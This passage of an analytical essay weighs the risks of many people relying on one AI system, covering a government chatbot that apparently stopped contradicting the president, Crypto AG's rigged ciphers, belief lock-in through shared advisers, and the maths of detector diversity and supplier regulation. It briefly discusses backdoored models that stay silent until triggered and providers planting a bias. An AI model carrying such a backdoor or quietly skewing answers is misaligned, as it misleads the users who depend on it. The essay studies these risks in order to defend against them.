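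The other case is America.gov, a US government chatbot that *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) says was built with help from Gemini and Grok. On its first day, 29 September, it answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election by citing official findings that fraud hadn't changed the outcome. A day later, its reply was "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether officials had changed the settings, and that the chatbot still contradicted the president about inflation. Journalists, including the CNN fact-checker credited in *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (Raw Story, 2026), could spot the change because the first answer was on record. A senator had also posted a screenshot of one of the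 early replies. Without those records, the refusal would have looked like ordinary caution. But only the government could restore the old answer, and the White House didn't call the new one a mistake.

### Crypto AG's weakened ciphers

Crypto AG's customers used a compromised defence for decades. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) recounts that the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly agreed in 1970 to run the company together. Miller's *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (2020), the newspaper investigation that exposed the operation, reports that they had the company sell cipher machines whose codes they could break, and that the CIA read the messages of allies and enemies for decades. The weakened machines still encrypted and decrypted messages, so they seemed to customers to work perfectly.

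De Maesschalck (2020), in *US and Germany secretly owned Swiss cryptography company*, quotes the Washington Post's account of several warnings. Documents released in the 1970s revealed incriminating letters between Crypto's founder and a pioneer of the NSA, the American code-breaking agency. Careless remarks by officials, including President Reagan, alerted some of the targets. In 1992, Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen, who did not know that the machines were rigged. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, called the 2020 revelations "not new news". Yet the firm stayed in business until 2018. Suspicions were easy to deny, and to confirm them a government needed code-breakers who could find a weakness hidden by some of the best in the world.

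Several other European intelligence services could have exposed the weakness, but they had reason to keep quiet because they were also reading messages from rigged machines. A fraud gang that finds a blind spot in a popular scam detector has the same reason to keep quiet, as does a foreign government that finds a backdoor it can use.

### How a silent failure comes to light

How quickly people discover a failure depends more on its symptoms than on the harm it does. A flaw that costs each of 10 million people one cent a day would cost them about $2,800 in total if it were as obvious as Google's stray slash and lasted 40 minutes, but about $1.8 billion if it were as hard to notice as Crypto AG's ciphers and lasted 50 years. Attackers who plan to use a flaw more than once therefore have good reason to keep its effects small. Backdoors are an extreme case, since laboratory tests suggest that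 they can show no symptoms until someone uses the trigger.

When a failure has no symptoms, someone has to compare the system's answers with something else to notice it. Common knowledge was enough in Google's case, and an earlier answer was enough for America.gov. A second provider can also provide a comparison if it doesn't share the flaw, as can people who are still able to judge claims themselves. But rival chatbots disagree so often that a new flaw can go unnoticed. In Renault and colleagues' study, Grok and Perplexity contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts that both rated. If a malicious update to one of them raised that to 14.6%, no ordinary user would notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a researcher would have to compare the chatbots on about 19,000 posts before the update and as many after it, or fewer if the questions were the same both times. A program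 could easily do this, but someone would have to start it before the update.

Whoever finds the problem must also be able and willing to act on it. Providers can act fastest, and OpenAI and Cloudflare have both published unflattering accounts of their own mistakes. But a provider that planted a bias won't report it. One advantage of having several providers is that each has a commercial reason to find and publicise the others' failures. Journalists and regulators can also force a repair, as long as the public still believes them when a chatbot contradicts them.

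### Errors about values

Facts could eventually settle all these cases. A liver test has a correct reading, and a cipher is either breakable or not. People also ask chatbots questions that have no such facts to settle them, such as how much weight to give the suffering of animals or the interests of people who aren't yet born.

Such questions matter most in the long reflection, a proposal by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and permanent collapse, then take its time, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), treats the long reflection as an ideal to approximate. He recommends a "morally exploratory" world in which different societies try different ways of living and better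 ideas can win people over. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that somebody would need enough power to stop everyone else from acting in the meantime, and that such power would itself be dangerous.

People who spent centuries on these questions would almost certainly ask AI for help, and a bias in a shared adviser could then change the standard by which they later judged its advice. A scam victim still wants their money back, so they can recognise the error when they see their bank statement. But if an adviser gradually persuades someone that animal suffering hardly matters, they will think they used to be sentimental and won't see the change as an error.

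The change could also be too slow for anyone to notice. Suppose people's average view on some question is scored from 0 to 100, and a shared adviser's view is always one point higher than its users' average. If users close a fifth of that gap each year, and the provider retrains the adviser on their new views, the average rises 0.2 points a year. No survey would detect that from one year to the next, but it adds up to 20 points in a century. People in each generation would find the adviser's views very close to their own.

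### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a feedback loop of this kind. The paper defines "lock-in" as one set of beliefs becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. In the model, people try to estimate an unknown number from their own noisy measurements, and all of them consult one AI. The AI's answer consists largely of what its users have told it, but each user treats it as independent evidence. Users therefore count their own opinions twice and become more confident, and the AI then learns from that confidence.

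The outcome depends on a single condition. Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, *λ₁* the weight that the AI gives each user's view, and *λ₂* the weight that each user gives the AI's view, where 1 means as much weight as their own. The group never settles on the true value if

(*N* − 1)*λ₁λ₂* > 1

The left-hand side is the total weight a piece of evidence has after one trip from a user to the AI and back to all the users. If it is 1.1, evidence from the start has 117 times its original weight after 50 trips, and new measurements can't outweigh it. If it is 0.9, the old evidence has shrunk to about half a percent of its original weight after 50 trips, and new measurements outweigh it. With 100 users, both weights need only be greater than 0.1 for lock-in.

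A group that never reaches the exact truth may still get very close, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. With 100 users whose errors are independent, the locked-in value is an average of many early measurements, so it will usually be much more accurate than any one person's first guess. The loop does more damage when the early evidence misleads everyone in the same direction, because better evidence then arrives too late to correct the shared error. Qiu and colleagues also point out that fact-checking and other sources of knowledge work against lock-in, and that people may trust each source less as a group grows.

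By the same formula, dividing people among several AIs could prevent lock-in. If both weights are 0.2, the left-hand side is 4 for one AI with 100 users but only 0.4 for each of ten AIs with ten users. However, an AI with fewer users would probably give each of them more weight, and lock-in would return if both weights rose above about 0.32. Qiu and colleagues warn that personalised AI may only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

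They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, each starting with an opinion from a debating forum on Reddit. Another copy summarised the group's opinions and presented the summary as expert advice. On all four topics, the group ended up close together near one end of the scale, even though opinions on one topic had started evenly split. But copies of one model may be much quicker to agree than people, and these copies received no new evidence that could have changed their opinions.

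The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of messages from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT's models, covering about 838,000 conversations by 167,000 users. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in people's messages. Variety fell over time among people who used GPT-4 but rose among those who used GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They say they aren't yet certain why the drops happened. People may have started to use the new versions for different tasks.

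### Agreement and moral progress

Even a clear loss of variety of opinion wouldn't prove that anything had gone wrong. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, and few people would want more disagreement about it. The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that liberal values spread across very different cultures over several centuries, and that the best explanation is that people were getting closer to the moral truth. A good AI adviser might speed this up by showing people the weak points in their arguments, and the result could look just like lock-in from the outside.

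How people came to agree affects how likely they are to be right. Suppose a community that thinks through a moral question for itself has a 70% chance of choosing the right one of two answers. If ten communities do so independently and all agree, the odds that they are right are about 4,800 to 1. If all ten followed one adviser with the same 70% chance, the odds are only 7 to 3. Nobody can measure that 70% for a moral question, and the same doubt applies to Huemer's argument, because trade, conquest and imitation can spread a value whether or not it is true. But agreement is still better evidence when the groups didn't share an adviser.

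Separate advisers could also make agreement impossible. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025), a piece of speculative fiction, imagines a future in which each political camp has its own AI. The AIs come to agree about facts that people can check soon, such as next month's figures, but each develops a worldview that is hard to test and teaches its users to distrust the other AIs. The most accurate AI is slow, expensive and unpopular. Gooen's scenario suggests that MacAskill's exploratory world would need more than variety, because better ideas can win people over only if people still hear the other side's arguments and are free to change advisers.

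## When is diversity worth a loss of accuracy?

Most of the earlier comparisons used the same miss rate for one shared defensive AI and for ten separate ones, which favoured the ten. If small providers miss more, their users are better protected against a rare joint failure but have a weaker defence every day. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on how quickly harm grows with the number of victims.

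### One good system against ten weaker ones

Suppose one system misses 0.5% of manipulative messages and ten others, with equal numbers of users, each miss 2%. These rates are illustrative, as are the correlations, costs and false-alarm rates in the calculations that follow.

If harm is proportional to the number of victims, as in most ordinary fraud, only the average miss rate matters, so the single system is four times better.

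Harm may instead grow with the square of the fraction of people a message fools. This happens if each victim suffers more when others believe the same falsehood, for example because fewer people are left to object to it. If the harm is 1 when a message fools everyone, it is 0.01 when a message fools a tenth of the population. The single system fools everyone 0.5% of the time and nobody otherwise, so its expected harm is 0.005 × 1², or 0.005.

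With ten systems, a message can fool any number of tenths. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, and the average here is the miss rate, *q*. Score a system 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and its score has a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). Averaging *k* independent scores divides that variance by *k*. If any two systems have an error correlation of *r*, a portion *r* of the variance remains however many systems there are, and only the other 1 − *r* shrinks. The expected harm is therefore

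*q*² + *q*(1 − *q*)(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

For ten independent systems this is 0.0004 + 0.0196 × 0.1, or about 0.0024, which is about half the harm from the single system. The advantage disappears when *r* reaches about 0.15. Adding more systems of the same quality doesn't help much, because even an unlimited number of them would cause more harm than the single system once *r* passed about 0.23.

In other cases, such as a two-way vote, a message may do harm only if it fools most people. The single system then fails on 0.5% of messages. If the ten systems are independent, six or more of them miss the same message about once in 80 million messages. In practice, nearly all the danger comes from misses with a cause common to all ten. If a share *c* of each system's misses have such a cause, *c* × 2% of messages fool most people, so the ten systems do better than the single one when *c* is below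 about a quarter. At that point, the correlation between the systems' errors is also about 0.25. The result hardly changes if the systems have no single gap in common and the difficulty of messages instead follows a beta distribution.

| Miss rate of each of the ten systems | Break-even *r* if harm grows with the square | Break-even share of common misses if harm needs a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 50% |
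| 2% | 0.15 | 25% |
| 3% | 0.05 | 17% |
| 4% | None: the single system always wins | 12.5% |

Cutting the small systems' miss rate from 2% to 1% almost triples the correlation their failures can have before diversity stops being worth the loss of accuracy. A government that wants diversity might therefore achieve as much by helping small providers improve as by making them more different.

A lower threshold for harm favours the single system. If fooling a fifth of the population is enough to cause harm, ten independent systems fail 1.6% of the time, three times as often as the single system. If the threshold is three tenths, they fail 0.09% of the time.

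Nobody has measured *r* for defensive AIs, but other measurements aren't encouraging. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 between different models' errors on estimation questions, using the measures least sensitive to extreme values. Estimating a number is different from detecting a scam, but attackers who test their messages on several detectors will also make shared misses more frequent than they are in a random sample.

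The calculations for squared and majority harm also leave out ordinary losses, which the ten weaker systems increase. Suppose a message that fooled everyone would cost its victims $1 billion directly and also cause wider harm that grows with the square of the share of people fooled. Using ten independent systems would add an average of $15 million per message in direct losses. The reduction in wider harm would outweigh those losses only if the wider harm from fooling everyone exceeded about $5.7 billion. Few scams would cause that much harm, but a false story that started a war could.

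### Second opinions

Dividing people among ten systems leaves each person with a 2% miss rate. Someone who consults two of those systems and heeds a warning from either is fooled only when both miss the message. With *r* = 0.15, that happens with probability 0.02² + 0.15 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.33%, which is lower than the miss rate of the single, more accurate system.

Acting on a warning from either of two systems raises more false alarms than relying on one. Suppose that each system wrongly flags 1% of genuine messages, with the same correlation of 0.15. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 of them manipulative, one system misses two manipulations and raises 99 false alarms. Two systems miss 0.33 manipulations on average and raise 182 false alarms. That is 50 extra false alarms for each extra manipulation caught, so acting on either system's warning makes sense if a miss does more than 50 times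 as much harm as a false alarm. A miss easily does that much harm when a large bank transfer is at stake, but usually not when the message is a doubtful celebrity story.

Majority voting is a common compromise in larger groups, but another threshold may work better. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that choosing how many votes to require, instead of using a majority, reduced the average loss from errors by about 13%, even when the calculation ignored correlation. Accounting for correlation changed the chosen threshold about 41% of the time, but the calculation that ignored it still achieved 82% of the total gain.

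Adding a third system may help little. If the correlation of 0.15 comes from a gap that all the systems share, acting on a warning from any of three systems, rather than either of two, lowers the miss rate only from 0.33% to 0.31%, and false alarms keep rising. More protection would then require a system without that gap.

Users of the good system gain from a second opinion too, even a worse one. If one system misses a fraction *p* of messages and another misses *q*, both miss the same message with probability

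*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Pairing the system that misses 0.5% with one that misses 2%, at *r* = 0.15, gives a joint miss rate of about 0.16%, about a third of the better system's rate alone. The second system only has to be available when the stakes are high, and doesn't need to be popular or to replace the first.

The most accurate candidate may be the wrong choice for a second system. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses this choice with a model in which each system's errors depend partly on a factor common to all systems and partly on chance specific to that system. For example, a buyer whose present system misses 0.5% of scams might choose between a candidate that misses 1%, with errors correlated at 0.5 with the present system's, and a candidate that misses 2%, with a correlation of 0.15. The present system and the first candidate would both miss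 0.36% of scams, compared with 0.16% for the present system and the second candidate. In a test of 10,000 scams, the present system would miss about 50, of which the more accurate candidate would catch 14 and the less accurate one 34.

### What independence costs

Making models' errors less correlated can require giving up some accuracy. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold analyze part of this tradeoff. They study a method that trains several models, each accurate on its own, and ask how far it can reduce the joint error, the chance that all the models misjudge the same input.

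The question is simplest to answer when models train on separate data. Suppose a model has probability *q* of misjudging a certain message, depending on which random sample of data it learned from. If *t* models each learn from their own sample, they all misjudge the message with probability *qᵗ*. When *q* is 10%, three models reduce the joint error to one in 1,000 and six reduce it to one in a million, but six models need six times as much data as one.

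Cohen and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this kind of data requirement in every case. To guarantee a joint error of at most *γ* on a particular input, a method may need an amount of data that grows in proportion to log(1/*γ*), the same rate as with separate samples. At that rate, reducing the joint error from one in 1,000 to one in a million roughly doubles the data required.

The proof relies on a kind of case missing from the training data. Suppose that a new fraud makes up one message in 10,000 and that several models learn from the same 10,000 messages. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no example of the fraud, in which case the models can't distinguish it from other messages they have never seen. They could guess by flagging some unfamiliar messages, but a model that flagged many would no longer be accurate. In the proof, all the models together flag less than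 half of the unfamiliar messages, so there is at least an even chance that they all miss the fraud. It takes a sample of about 46,000 messages to reduce the chance that it contains no example of the fraud to 1%, and about 138,000 to reduce it to one in a million.

Adding models doesn't solve this problem. The paper concludes that running several of them "provides false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams".

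Some errors come from chance within the training process, such as a model's random starting weights. Retraining on the same data can then produce a model that gets the message right. Cohen and colleagues give a guarantee for training methods that are "replicable", which means that with the same random choices they nearly always reach the same verdict whatever sample they learn from. If the verdict changes with probability at most *ρ*, then for at least a fraction 1 − √*ρ* of samples, the joint error of *k* runs is at most

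(2*q* + √*ρ*)ᵏ

With *q* at 5% and *ρ* at 1%, three runs have a joint error of at most 0.8% on at least 90% of samples. The guarantee does not cover the other 10%. Replicable methods also need a lot of data, roughly in proportion to 1/*ρ*² or more, so collecting separate samples is usually better for someone who wants only a few models. This limits the benefit of Hedden and Raghavan's proposal to randomise a monoculture. A provider that trained ten versions of its detector on the same data would protect the population from unlucky training runs, but not from a type of fraud missing from that data.

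A shared base model can be just as harmful as shared data. Suppose that nine in ten possible base models produce detectors with a 1% chance of missing a certain message, and the tenth produces detectors with a 91% chance. The average chance is 10%. Three detectors built on separately chosen base models all miss the message one time in 1,000. If they share a base model, all three miss it 7.5% of the time, because one bad choice affects all of them. Retraining only the final layer of specialisation can't generally fix this.

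Cohen and colleagues consider a developer with a fixed amount of data, who can train one model on all of it or two models on half each. Each half-data model will usually be less accurate than the single model. But when a perfect rule exists among those the models can learn, the guaranteed limit on how often both are wrong about the same message is lower than the limit on the single model's error, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. Defensive AI rarely has a perfect rule to learn, since some genuine messages look just like scams. Without one, two separately trained models that each miss 2% of scams might both miss anywhere from 0.04% to 2% of them, depending on whether the same scams are hard for both to detect.

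### Separate data, staggered updates and human checks

In the case of the missing fraud, however, pooling the providers' data is better than keeping it apart. If ten providers each collect 10,000 messages, each has a 37% chance of having no example of the new fraud, and the chance that all ten lack one is about 0.005%. If they pool their 100,000 messages, the chance that the pool lacks an example is also about 0.005%. Pooling therefore makes a gap in any one provider's training data far less likely, without changing the risk that all ten have the gap.

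Separate data is more valuable when providers collect it in different ways. Bank records of disputed payments, for example, might include frauds that victims are too embarrassed to report to a detector's provider. Separate sources also limit the damage from poisoned data. Providers could therefore share examples of known frauds while keeping some of their other sources, and the people who label them, separate. Separate teams aren't enough, though. Knight and Leveson's students worked alone and still made the same mistakes.

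Staggered updates, like those CrowdStrike promised after its 2024 failure, give users of a single system some of the protection that diversity would, but repairs arrive later. In the earlier example of an attacker who takes $100,000 a day through a known gap, a five-day delay for the last 99% of users would cost them $495,000. Urgent repairs therefore need a faster route, though an insider could also use it to send a malicious update.

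The provider could look for silent flaws before a wider release by running the old and new versions on a million test messages and asking people to examine each changed verdict. If one verdict in 1,000 changed, they would have 1,000 cases to review. The review could reveal a new bias, but not a blind spot that both versions share or a backdoor whose trigger isn't among the test messages.

People can provide a useful second opinion even if they make more errors than an AI. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) compared forecasts of how much work software projects would take. In the one dataset that included human estimates, the computer models' errors had an average correlation of 0.92 with one another but only 0.31 to 0.34 with the human errors. If missed scams followed the same pattern, and one AI missed 2% of scams, adding a second AI with the same miss rate would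 reduce the share that went undetected only to 1.8%. Adding a person who missed 10% of scams would reduce it to about 1.5%. According to the paper, a low correlation doesn't prove that people used independent information. Estimating a software project is also very different from recognising a scam.

A person can also take over if the AI has to be switched off, provided that someone can switch it off. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) describes a study by the information company Wolters Kluwer, which found most banks unprepared to stop or report an AI model that goes badly wrong. A bank could prepare by running its fraud desk without AI for one day a month. It would catch fewer frauds that day, but it would find out whether the fallback works.

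### Rules for shared suppliers

Financial regulators already supervise some suppliers that many firms depend on. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires most of these firms to have a strategy for the risks from outside technology suppliers, including the use of several vendors where applicable (European Union, 2022). They also need tested plans for leaving a supplier that supports an important function. Before signing a contract for such a function, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on it or a closely connected supplier (European Union, *Article 29 Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level*, 2022).

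These duties help each firm but might not reveal that a thousand firms have chosen the same supplier. European supervisors therefore collect registers of firms' technology contracts to find suppliers that matter to the whole system. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the supervisors also weigh how easily firms could replace a supplier. Nothing comparable exists for the defensive AI that the public uses, so nobody knows exactly how many scam detectors depend on each base model.

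In November 2025, the supervisors designated 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The supervisors can demand information from these companies, inspect them and make recommendations. Anthropic and OpenAI aren't on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, but set no timetable.

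Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The first four, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, came under supervision on 13 July 2026. Financial Institutions News (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had recommended including AI providers too. The government can add more companies. According to its *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, regulators can make and enforce rules for the companies it has designated.

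Both regimes were designed mainly to address interruptions of service. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) describes the British oversight as limited to the resilience of the services these companies provide to financial firms. A fraud detector that stays online but approves the same fraudulent payment at fifty banks could still meet a target for uninterrupted service. To catch such failures, supervisors would have to test the detectors together and publish, or at least record, how often they miss the same cases.

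Central banks have started paying more attention to such risks. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes European Central Bank research which found that firms may share risks from the same AI technology even if they use it for different tasks. The researchers called for stronger oversight of critical providers. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators have been questioning banks about their use of advanced AI, while European supervisors press banks to improve their recovery plans. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has proposed 12 principles for firms that adopt AI, according to Funcas (2026).

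A rule requiring two vendors will achieve little if both build on the same base model. Public bodies that buy defensive AI could ask bidders to disclose their base models and main sources of training data, then score each bidder on the messages the existing system misses. Bidders might train for a fixed test, so the buyer would need to keep the messages secret and replace them regularly.

Competition rules affect how evenly people are spread across existing providers. When market shares are unequal, the term 1/*k* in the formula for squared harm is replaced by the chance that two randomly chosen people use the same system. This chance equals the sum of the squared market shares, which competition authorities use to measure concentration. It was about 40% for web visits to chatbots in October 2026, by Momentic's figures. At that level, independent systems that each miss 2% would have an expected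 harm of 0.0082, which is worse than the 0.005 from one system that misses 0.5%. Even with uncorrelated errors, concentration would have to fall below about 23% before using several systems led to less expected harm than using the single one.

Harm that requires fooling a majority is even more sensitive to market shares. If one of ten providers has more than half of the users, a message fools most people whenever that provider misses it, which is 2% of the time. The population then gets the poor accuracy of the ten systems without their protection against a joint failure. Rules that let people choose their own scam detector on any phone, or that stop a company from making its own assistant the only convenient one, could reduce the largest share. A November 2026 paper by the British trade association techUK examined how more competition and choice among AI and cloud suppliers could help financial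 firms, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). But if most people freely choose the same provider because it is the most accurate, a regulator could spread them out only by giving some of them worse protection on ordinary days.
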